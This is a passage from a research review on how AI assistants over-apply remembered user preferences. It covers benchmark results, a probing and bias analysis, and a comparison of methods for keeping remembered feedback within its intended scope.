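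Another model acted as a judge and sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about users. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims rested on a stereotype or nothing. A human checked 400 of the claims and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim went too far.

Part of this was unavoidable, because a model asked to describe a home it has no information about has to make things up. The rate was 58% for that task and 27% for choosing a gift. When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to list what they could infer from the three facts, the same judge faulted just 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a model can keep such a list short and safe, but the models clearly could be more careful than they were in the writing tasks.

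A guess about a user does more harm once it is in memory. In a small trial with two made-up users, GPT-5.5's record of inferred traits grew from about 19 to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. "Urban professional lifestyle" stayed in the record even after one user described visiting a big city for the first time. The prompt encouraged this by telling models to keep earlier entries. An invented preference is worse than a real one whose scope has been lost, because the user never wanted it applied anywhere.

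### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) give the best explanation of over-personalization so far in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*. They split the task into knowing whether a preference applies, deciding whether to use it, and writing an answer that carries out the decision. They then used the letters from BenchPreS and an English translation of part of RPEval to test where four open models, with 8 to 31 billion weights, went wrong.

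Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS when asked only to mark each preference "apply" or "suppress". But when it was asked only to write the letters, it often used those preferences anyway. GPT-5.4, using a checklist made from the unsuitable preferences, scored this leakage at 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. So Gemma could tell that emojis didn't belong in a loan application but would often include them.

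The model might have stopped representing which preferences were suitable once it had to write a letter. To check, Jang and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct label from a model's internal activations. They trained a probe on activations from the labelling task and tested it on activations from the writing task.

The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen suitable preference gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the middle and later layers, the probes mostly scored between 0.8 and 1, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 0.5. These layers therefore still contained information about which preferences were suitable, in much the same form. That doesn't prove the model used the information, and higher probe confidence didn't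 reliably mean better behaviour.

Next, Jang and colleagues asked for the labels and the answer in a single response, which made the decision visible. When Ministral-3-8B only had to label preferences, it correctly marked 84% of the unsuitable ones in BenchPreS for suppression. When it also had to answer, that fell to 19%, while the share of suitable preferences it labelled "apply" rose from 87% to 100%. Its answers mostly followed its labels. Across four models and three datasets, answers that followed a wrong label were more common than answers that departed from a correct one in 11 of the 12 combinations.

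Gemma fit this pattern less well. On BenchPreS it still suppressed 90% of the unsuitable preferences, and it used fewer of the suitable ones than before. The labelling prompts in this comparison differed in ways other than the request for an answer, so Jang and colleagues ran a stricter test.

### A better-controlled comparison

At the moment when a model labels a preference, it gives each label a probability. Jang and colleagues combined the two into a score,

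s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress),

which is above zero when the model favours applying the preference. They measured it under three prompts that differed only in what was to come after the labels: nothing, the fixed phrase "Task completed.", or a personalized answer. The model never reached that second step, so any difference came from the mere announcement of it.

For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, announcing an answer raised the score by 3.03 on average, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 21. Announcing the fixed phrase raised it by only 0.11. Gemma's score rose by 5.17 when an answer was announced and fell by 0.47 when the phrase was announced, so it had the same tendency even though its labels in the earlier test hadn't shown it. Announcing an answer raised the score in all 12 combinations, though sometimes only slightly. Earlier mistakes leading to later ones couldn't explain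 these increases, because the researchers had filled in all the earlier labels correctly.

The irony study separated a judge's skill from its readiness to call a remark ironic, and the same distinction matters here. A higher score could mean that a model is worse at telling suitable preferences from unsuitable ones (a loss of sensitivity) or only that it is more ready to apply all of them (a response bias). The made-up numbers below illustrate the difference for a letter to the tax office.

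| Preference | Suitable? | Score when only labelling | With a response bias | With lost sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold headings | Yes | +3 | +5.5 | +1 |
| Short paragraphs | Yes | +2 | +4.5 | −1 |
| Humorous tone | No | −1 | +1.5 | +2 |
| Emojis | No | −2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nickname | No | −3 | −0.5 | −2 |

When the model only labels, every suitable preference scores above zero and every unsuitable one scores below, so all five labels are right. The bias adds 2.5 to each score. The humorous tone and the emojis now score above zero and end up in the letter. But the suitable preference still scores higher in all six possible pairs of a suitable and an unsuitable preference, so the AUC is still 1.

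In the last column, the suitable preference scores higher in only three of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.5. Subtracting 2.5 from every score would remove the bias completely, but subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the ranking in the last column.

The real models looked much more like the biased one. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the change in AUC was within the margin Jang and colleagues had set for noise. But some of those margins were wide, and nine of the 12 changes were slightly negative, so the models may also have lost a little sensitivity. Subtracting an estimate of the shift reduced leakage, which is good evidence that the bias caused some of it.

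Unlike attraction to the wording of the preferences, this explanation can account for the difference between the three prompts, which all contained the same preferences in the same words. Attraction may still add to the leakage once the model starts writing. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Jang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, from low to high, its leakage on BenchPreS barely changed, from 8.04 to 8.06.

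The diagnosis is less certain for ordinary answers, where the model writes no labels. Writing the labels first cut Gemma's leakage on BenchPreS from 9.44 to 1.83, even though the labels were a little worse than before. When Gemma simply writes a letter, it may be making no separate decision about each preference, rather than a biased one. Jang and colleagues don't establish why the prospect of an answer has this effect. Yoon and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for following preferences and gives them little practice in leaving one out. That would fit, but it hasn't been tested.

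These results also conflict with RPEval, in which GPT-5 correctly ignored only 12% of irrelevant preferences. The smaller models here suppressed 74% to 81% of them when they only had to label preferences stated outright. The models, language and prompts all differed between the two studies. Jang and colleagues also offered two labels instead of three, leaving out "support", which a model could easily choose when a preference is slightly connected. GPT-5's very low score may be due largely to how the question was posed.

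### Results on newer models

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested several models released since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 1,227 pairs of situations in which the preference and the request stay the same. In one pair, a user who likes mouth-numbingly hot food asks what to order at a noodle place. She is eating alone in the first situation, and in the second she is sharing her bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. Her preference should guide the answer only when she is eating alone.

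Each model did the task in two ways, by choosing among four ready-made replies and by writing its own.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
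| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Choosing and writing are scored differently, so the first two columns aren't strictly comparable. A fairer check uses only the pairs on which a model chose correctly both times. Even on those pairs, the eight models used the preference in both written answers 72% to 92% of the time. Jang and colleagues found the same gap between judging and writing in much weaker models. The ready-made replies may have helped the models choose correctly by showing that the preference could be set aside.

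The rates for written answers probably overstate how often models misapply preferences. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit at a market for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. The test counted this as a failure, but such a user might well agree with the advice. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as one dish if the user is alone and another if she has company, although many users would be happy with that.

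These figures suggest that models still apply remembered preferences where they don't belong, but the tasks are too different to tell whether GPT-6 Astra is more or less selective than GPT-5.2 was.

### How far to trust the rates

Models did most of the grading in all of these studies. In BenchPreS, the judge only had to detect whether a letter contained features such as emojis, and it agreed with people on 89% of 300 cases. Errors on that scale couldn't produce misapplication rates of 41% or 86%, but they do make small differences between models unreliable.

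Judging whether a preference *should* have affected an answer is harder. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) planted known errors in personalized answers and asked five models to identify them. When an answer failed to use a preference that applied, people recognized the error 94% of the time and the best model 64%. The models often detected an error but mistook it for the opposite one, using a preference that didn't apply. A model that makes this mistake when judging answers would make over-personalization look more common than it is.

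Other judges instead favor personalized answers too much. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, written with and without their memories. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 39% of the time and the one without 42% of the time, and otherwise saw little difference. Automatic judges chose the answers with memory considerably more often than the users did.

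Users preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it by 60% to 31%. The researchers had picked questions on which memory made a large difference, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. When ten of the users repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time.

BenchPreS also leaves out ambiguous cases. Yoon and colleagues dropped every case on which their three labellers disagreed, and they excluded whole situations where people might reasonably differ about tone, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. This makes the errors hard to dispute, since nearly everyone would agree that an explanation of a rental history shouldn't sound like a comedian wrote it. But the rates don't cover the cases where a user's own view of a preference's scope matters most.

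The main limitation of these tests as evidence about verbal feedback is that researchers wrote the preferences in advance, and no test begins with a user correcting an answer. Feng and colleagues tested preferences that a model had to infer from earlier conversations, but they wrote those conversations to fit preferences they had already chosen. They also collected 100 bad answers from a commercial assistant, which shows that the problem occurs in real use but not how often. In *The Memory Trap*, Claude models wrote notes about upset users, which is closer to real feedback, though those users were also made up.

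A real correction might be easier to confine to the right context, because it comes with a situation, such as an email to the boss, provided the memory records that situation. Users also often correct a model by asking it to leave something out, whereas in the failures that Yoon and colleagues describe, the model always adds something. A judge can spot a joke in a loan application much more easily than emojis wrongly left out of a birthday message, since plenty of birthday messages have none anyway.

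## What keeps remembered feedback within its scope?

C3PO encodes the scope of feedback in the model's weights, which requires a training run for each piece of feedback. When feedback is stored in memory instead, developers can set its scope without changing the weights. They can do this in a separate component, in the memory search, in the prompt, or in the memory entry itself.

Suppose a consultant in Boston is editing a report for a client in London and tells her assistant, "Use British spelling." The remark certainly applies to this report and probably to an email to the same client, but probably not to a report for a client in Chicago. The assistant shouldn't apply it to the code for her website, because browsers recognize "color" in a stylesheet but not "colour".

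### A separate gate

Two systems from 2022 separated whether feedback applies from what it should change. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues worked with models that label text, such as by marking restaurant reviews as positive or negative. A developer corrects such a model with a patch, a sentence of the form "if c, then q". The patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good" should affect "The tacos were the bomb" but not a report that the police found a bomb in the restaurant.

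A gate estimates g(x, c), the probability that condition c holds for text x. An interpreter predicts the label I(x, q) on the assumption that q is true. The system mixes this with the original model's prediction f(x):

Fix(x) = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x).

Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 30% chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 95%, and the gate's value is 0.9. The patched prediction is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 89%. For the police report, a gate value near zero leaves the original prediction almost unchanged.

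Developers train the gate and the interpreter once, on made-up examples, and can then add or delete patches without further training. To make sure the interpreter used the patches, Murty and colleagues took words that gave away the answer in the training examples and replaced them with invented ones such as "wug". The meaning of "wug" changed between examples, and only the patch gave it.

The hardest real reviews were those that praised the food and criticized the service, or the reverse. On these reviews, the share of predictions that matched an applicable patch rose from 52% to 80%, and 99.4% of predictions stayed the same where the patch didn't apply. Putting the patches in the prompt raised the share of matching predictions only to 56%. On two other datasets, fine-tuning needed about 100 labelled examples or more to perform as well as a handful of patches. On a third, it needed only 16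 examples, but further fine-tuning made the model worse at reading words like "bomb" literally.

The gate's probabilities weren't always reliable. In the task of telling whether two people were married, six of seven patches lowered the model's score when used alone, yet all seven together raised it from 65.5 to 72.9. The system uses only the patch with the highest gate value, and the gate often ranked the patches correctly even when it applied single ones in the wrong places. The apply bias in personal assistants is similar in that the ranking is mostly correct but the threshold is wrong.

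Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, used a switch instead of a mixture. Their system, SERAC, stores each correction as text. A classifier estimates the probability that a new input x falls within the scope of each stored correction. If β is the highest of these probabilities and z* is the correction it belongs to, the answer is

f̃(x) = f(x) if β < 0.5, and h(z*, x) if β ≥ 0.5,

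where f is the original model and h is a second, often smaller model that answers in the light of the correction. An input that the classifier places out of scope therefore gets exactly the answer it would have had before. By the threshold rule for "Too long", a cut-off of 0.5 suits only cases where both mistakes are equally bad. "Colour" in a stylesheet is worse than "color" in an email to London, so the cut-off for code should be higher.

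SERAC's errors clustered near the boundary of a correction's scope. In one test, a correction gave the class of the warship USS Lawrence, and a near-scope question was about USS Sumner. The classifier was right on 99.6% of unrelated questions, 96.7% of near-scope ones, and 85.5% of in-scope questions that took some reasoning to connect to the correction. When the second model had the correction, it answered 98.7% of those in-scope questions correctly, so deciding whether a correction applied was harder than applying it. In a fact-checking test, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.3% on unrelated claims to 70.6% on near-scope ones, many of which differed only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 deaths. A slower classifier that processed the correction and the claim together cut unwanted changes from 25% to 7%.

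For the consultant, a patch might be "If the document is for the London client, then use British spelling." Someone has to write that condition, and the gate needs information about who the document is for, which a request like "tidy up the second section" doesn't include. Mixing also works better for labels than for prose, because with a gate value of 0.6, a report might have "colour" in one paragraph and "color" in the next. SERAC's switch would avoid that inconsistency, but its second model would have to write the whole report.

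Current models follow notes in a prompt far better than those of 2022 did, so newer gates mostly control what reaches the main model and don't need a second model. *MemArbiter* (2026) describes a gate for agents on long tasks. At every step, the gate marks each memory as focal (prominent in the prompt), ambient (present but less prominent) or hidden. The spelling rule could be focal while the agent drafts the London report and hidden while it edits the stylesheet.

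*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tests a memory system with a gate inside the model. The system stores the change that a remark makes to the model's internal activations, and the gate adds the change back only when a later conversation is on a matching topic. With the gate working, about 98% of replies to unrelated prompts were identical, token for token, to replies without any memory, compared with only 6% to 10% when the gate was forced open. The memory itself was less reliable. Because models represent negation weakly, one version recalled dislikes as likes, so "no American spelling" might become a preference for American spelling.

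### Searching by similarity

A gate that checks every stored remark gets slower as remarks accumulate. Retrieval instead fetches only the few remarks given in situations most like the current one.

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 such a memory. Each entry pairs a question GPT-3 misunderstood with the user's correction. In the paper's example, a user asks what word is similar to "good", and GPT-3 answers "wood", taking "similar" to mean similar in sound. The user explains that she meant similar in meaning. When she later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system finds the earlier question and adds her explanation to the prompt, and GPT-3 answers "amazed". Each answer also includes GPT-3's interpretation of the question, so a user can correct a misunderstanding without knowing the right answer. With simulated users, GPT-3's accuracy on word puzzles and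 moral judgements rose considerably as the memory grew.

The method assumes that feedback on one question applies to any similar question. A further step can discard irrelevant feedback, but that step receives only feedback selected by similarity.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, applied the same idea to people who correct a draft by rewriting it. Their method, CIPHER, has four steps:

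1. It represents the new document as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. It finds the k past documents whose embeddings are closest, and has the model merge the preferences stored with them into one description.
3. The model writes a draft that follows this description, and the user edits it.
4. If the edits are more than minimal, the model infers a preference that would explain them. The system stores this preference with the document's embedding.

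This adds at most three model calls per draft. Over 200 rounds with a user simulated by GPT-4, CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of the methods it was compared with. The simulated user's preferences depended only on the type of source document. For example, emails about personal problems had to be informal, and summaries of papers had to be structured and respectful. The experiment's design therefore made similarity a good guide, because similar documents nearly always called for the same style.

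The consultant's London and Chicago reports, however, may share a structure, a subject and most of their vocabulary, so a similarity search would probably fetch the spelling remark for both. It might also fail to fetch the remark for an email to London that says only "tell them I'll be late".

Feng and colleagues found that similarity is a poor guide to relevance. They used a standard embedding model to compare requests with preferences and sorted each pair into "ignore", "support" or "dominate". This gave the right label 36% of the time, hardly better than the one in three expected from guessing, and only 30% when the right label was "ignore". The test is a little unfair, because a similarity score isn't meant to distinguish "support" from "dominate". But the sleep-music example shows the underlying problem, which is that a preference can be close in topic to a request and still wrong for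 it.

PairPref's design shows this too, because any gate that compares only the request and the preference must produce the same result in both situations of a pair. Retrieving fewer statements doesn't solve this either. When Lu and colleagues cut the memory from 16 statements to the five most closely related, four of the five models they tested chose the preference more often in situations where it didn't fit. The fifth, GPT-6 Astra, did so slightly less often, dropping from 14.7% to 11.7%.

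Later work tries to train systems to distinguish memories that are appropriate to a request from those that are merely similar to it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) places a small trained network, MemGate, between the memory store and the model. MemGate compares the request's embedding with each memory's, then scales every number in the memory's embedding by a factor between 0 and 1. In principle, this could preserve the client facts in a memory about the London report while reducing the memory's effect on spelling.

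Simpler fixes have worked less well. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tested 30 combinations of models and memory systems for over-personalization, found that existing post-processing methods gave only limited improvement. These methods also often reduced useful personalization on a separate test of conversational memory.

### Telling the model to be selective

The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt which preferences to apply. Yoon and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt for their formal letters, telling the model to include only preferences that suited the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms or expectations.

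| Model | Misapplication | Appropriate application |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% → 12.8% | 88.7% → 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% → 14.0% | 87.9% → 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% → 21.5% | 87.3% → 86.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% → 40.7% | 87.6% → 84.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro went from the least selective of these models to the most selective, with fewer than one unsuitable preference in every two letters. A gain this large from two sentences is further evidence that models can recognize unsuitable preferences. The default prompt was also partly responsible for the problem. It included the line that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", which a model could easily read as an instruction to use them.

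The instruction also reversed the effect of reasoning in Qwen3 235B. By default, the version that reasons before answering misapplied more preferences than the version that doesn't. With the instruction, the reasoning version misapplied fewer than the other and used more of the suitable ones, so reasoning seems to help once the model has been told what to reason about.

Results on everyday requests are much weaker. The reminder in Feng and colleagues' prompt raised the share of irrelevant preferences that GPT-5 correctly ignored from 6% to only 12%. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the share of cases with every preference handled correctly fell from 48% with a plain prompt to 13% with the reminder.

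One likely reason for the difference is that letters to banks and tax offices have well-known norms, so a model can handle most cases by suppressing whatever violates them. No such norm covers what to suggest to someone choosing a gift for a cat. PairPref falls in between. Lu and colleagues tried a prompt explaining that a preference can be true of the user without applying now. Claude Opus 5 then chose the preference-based reply in 3.6% of the situations where the preference didn't fit, down from 11.5%. When models wrote their own answers, they still tended to apply the preference whether or not it fit.

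In the consultant's case, telling the model to apply remembered feedback selectively might be enough if the request mentions Chicago, since American readers expect American spelling. But it can't help much if the memory is only "prefers British spelling" and the request is only "write up the findings".

### Inferring what the user meant

Feng and colleagues' own method, RP-Reasoner, applies the reasoning of the Rational Speech Acts model to memory. It asks which intention would best explain the request, given what the assistant remembers:

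P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m),

where q is the request, m is the memory and i is one of three intentions: that the assistant should ignore a preference, take it into account, or follow it strictly.

A language model can't easily calculate these probabilities, so the method replaces them with rankings. For each intention, the model estimates what a user with that intention would ideally have typed and how far the real request is from that. The intention with the smallest gap ranks first. The model separately ranks the intentions by how likely a user with these preferences is to have or accept them. The method adds the two ranks, picks the intention with the lowest total, and breaks ties at random. The model then writes an answer that follows the chosen intention for each preference.

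Used alone, the ranking based on the request's wording made the model cautious about using preferences, while the ranking based on plausibility made it more willing to use them. The plausibility ranking differs slightly from the prior in the formula because its prompt includes the request.

With a single stated preference, the method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51% to 77% and GPT-5's from 52% to 76%, compared with 95% for people. GPT-5 correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 50% of the time, up from 6% but still well below the human rate. With several preferences at once, GPT-5 got the whole set right 30% of the time, up from 3%, compared with 73% for people. The method costs about twice as much as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A majority vote over three reasoning attempts costs even more and got the whole set right only 12% of the time.

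On the commercial assistant's failures, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for the plain prompt, so the method itself added about 25 percentage points. It got 83% of individual preferences right. Feng and colleagues summarize these results as resolving about 80% of the bad cases, but that figure includes cases the plain prompt already handled.

Suppose the consultant asks for a write-up of the Chicago findings. If she had wanted British spelling for American readers, she would probably have said so, which favours ignoring the preference. But the stored memory that she likes British spelling may favour using it. The middle option makes little sense, since a report can't sensibly use British spelling on only some pages. That leaves two options, each ranked first once and second once, so both total 3 and the method tosses a coin. Adding ranks discards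 how *much* better one explanation is than another, and with only two options any disagreement ends in a tie.

### Correcting the decision

If announcing an answer makes a model too ready to apply preferences, a developer can try to subtract the excess. Jang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their cases and measured how far the announcement raised the average score for suitable preferences (Δ_A) and unsuitable ones (Δ_S). The correction λ is the mean of the two:

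s̃ = s − λ, where λ = (Δ_A + Δ_S)/2.

The system uses s̃ in place of s whenever the model is about to label a preference. The model then writes its answer to fit the labels.

On the formal letters, Ministral-3-8B suppressed 71% of unsuitable preferences after the correction, up from 15%, and Gemma-4-31B suppressed 95%, up from 86%. On everyday requests with stated preferences, Ministral-3-8B improved from 55% to 70%, and Gemma-4-31B did not improve. The four models lost between 0 and 5 percentage points of the suitable preferences on those requests. The final answers to those requests changed little. Ministral-3-8B improved the most, with leakage falling from 5.37 to 4.94 on the ten-point scale.

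A single correction value can't suit every kind of request. For Gemma, Jang and colleagues measured a bias of 5.17 on the letters and 0.30 on the everyday requests. A correction tuned to letters would make the same model ignore preferences a user wanted applied to her dinner plans. The method also needs labelled examples and the model's probabilities. Companies that sell models through an interface often don't provide those probabilities in full.

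The same subtraction could also account for how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the score were a well-calibrated log-odds, the assistant would apply the preference when s̃ > log(c_apply/c_ignore), where c_apply is the harm of wrongly applying it and c_ignore is the harm of wrongly ignoring it. If wrongly applying it were three times as harmful, the assistant would subtract a further log 3, or about 1.1. Jang and colleagues didn't test this.

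The paper did test a simpler alternative that needs no access to probabilities. The model labels the preferences in one call, without writing an answer, and a second call writes the answer with those labels in the prompt. On the letters, leakage for the four models was between 1.1 and 3.3, compared with more than 9 when they just wrote the letter. When the models had to infer everyday preferences from past conversations, two did better with separate calls than with labels and answer in one response, and two did worse. Separating the steps removes the bias, but unclear cases are still hard to judge.

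Subtracting a correction from the model's score for British spelling would help the consultant if that score were already higher for the London report than for the Chicago report. With scores of 4 and 1 and a correction of 2.5, only the London report would keep its British spelling. If the memory doesn't mention the client, both reports may get the same score, and then no correction can make the model treat them differently.

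### Recording the scope when saving

All these methods try to recover the scope after the conversation has ended. When the consultant typed "Use British spelling", the client's name was on the page. Recording the name with the instruction at that point would give every later step more information about the instruction's scope.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns users' corrections of coding agents into rules with a defined scope. After a correction, a background process works out what behaviour the user wants, where it applies (for example across tasks or only in this project), and any conditions or exceptions. It uses the recent conversation as context but must base the rule on the user's own words. Instructions meant for a single task don't become lasting rules, and a rule stays inactive while its scope is unclear. At the start of each later turn, the system selects the rules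 that apply and reminds the agent that the user's current instructions take precedence. Where possible, it also checks the agent's work against the rules and asks for a revision if the agent has broken one.

Zhou and colleagues first tested how much the form of a rule matters, using six models and 29 checks drawn from real corrections. The agents satisfied 32% of the checks with no rules, 42.5% with a standard memory system, 55% with every rule in the prompt, and 54% with only the relevant ones. They satisfied 70% when the rules had an explicit scope and checks. Because this condition differed from the previous one in both scope and checks, the gain may come mostly from checking the work.

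In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39% of preferences on one benchmark when it used the full system, compared with 82% with the best competing memory and 100% with no memory. The improvement on a travel-planning benchmark was much smaller, from 16% to 13%. These results mainly measure undergeneralization, or how often agents broke rules they should have followed, and are less informative about how often agents applied a rule to a project where it didn't belong.

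The consultant's correction might become "use British spelling in documents for the London client, except in code". Some coding tools read instruction files from a project's folder, so a developer can limit an instruction to one project by putting it in that folder. This works well for the consultant if she keeps each client's documents in a separate folder, but it doesn't cover an email to the London client that she writes from somewhere else.

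Saving a remark is also the last good chance to catch a misreading of its purpose. *AMU* (2026) labels each remark by topic and communicative function before deciding whether to store it. It then records one stable fact in neutral wording and keeps the user's mood in a separate field. If the consultant had typed "Oh good, *more* American spelling", such a system might record the complaint instead of the apparent praise, if it labeled the remark correctly.

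Users can also state the scope of their feedback. In one test from *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), each past conversation comes with a rule about what to learn from it, such as only preferences about coffee. A user who mentions both dark roast and rock climbing then gets suggestions based on the coffee alone. Few people would write such a rule after every chat, so an assistant may have to ask what the scope is.

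### "Always, or just here?"

No published study appears to have measured when this question is worth asking, but the arithmetic for "Too long" also applies here. Suppose the assistant assigns a 40% chance to the consultant wanting British spelling everywhere and a 60% chance to her wanting it only for London. She will write ten more documents for other people. Limiting the rule to London is the better guess, but it has a 40% chance of being wrong for all ten, which averages to four wrong documents. Answering a one-line question would be much less trouble for her than dealing with four wrong documents.

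If she would notice the first wrong document and correct the assistant, the expected number of wrong documents from guessing falls to 0.4, and the choice between asking and guessing is less clear. Asking is therefore most useful when a rule will affect many later answers and its errors are easy to miss. A misspelt word is easier to spot than a caveat missing from a shortened answer, although an American writer may not notice "organisation" in a report for Chicago until her client points it out.

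Yoon and colleagues regard asking the user for confirmation as a partial remedy that works poorly for automated agents, since nobody may be there to reply. An agent could still hold back an unclear rule, as TellOnce does, and ask about it when the user returns.

### Comparing the methods

Researchers tested these methods on different tasks, so the scores don't show which method is best. A common test may be emerging. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a test for "memory scope overgeneralization", and *Memadapter* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt models, uses a nearly identical grading guide. In *Memadapter*, an answer can mention a remembered preference, but it passes only if its advice is sound and the preference doesn't control a decision outside its scope.

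The methods can also be combined. Recording the client with the remark and then judging relevance in a separate call would address the two problems with the best evidence: memories that have lost their context, and relevance decisions distorted by the answer the model is about to write.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gate | Training for the gate, and often a stated condition | A check of each stored remark, sometimes a second model | Errs on near-scope prompts and when the prompt omits a key fact |
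| Retrieval by similarity | A record of the situation behind each remark | A search, and up to three extra model calls in CIPHER | Fetches remarks from situations that only look alike |
| Instruction to be selective | Two sentences in the prompt | A few suitable preferences lost | Depends on the model, and can backfire where norms are unclear |
| Inference about intent | A capable model and an informative request | About twice the cost of step-by-step reasoning | Still uses many irrelevant preferences, and settles ties by chance |
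| Correction of the decision | Labelled examples and access to the model's probabilities | Some suitable preferences lost | One value doesn't fit all requests or repair a wrong ranking |
| Scope recorded when saving | The original conversation, or an answer from the user | Extra processing, or an interruption | A wrong scope persists, and an unclear rule may never take effect |
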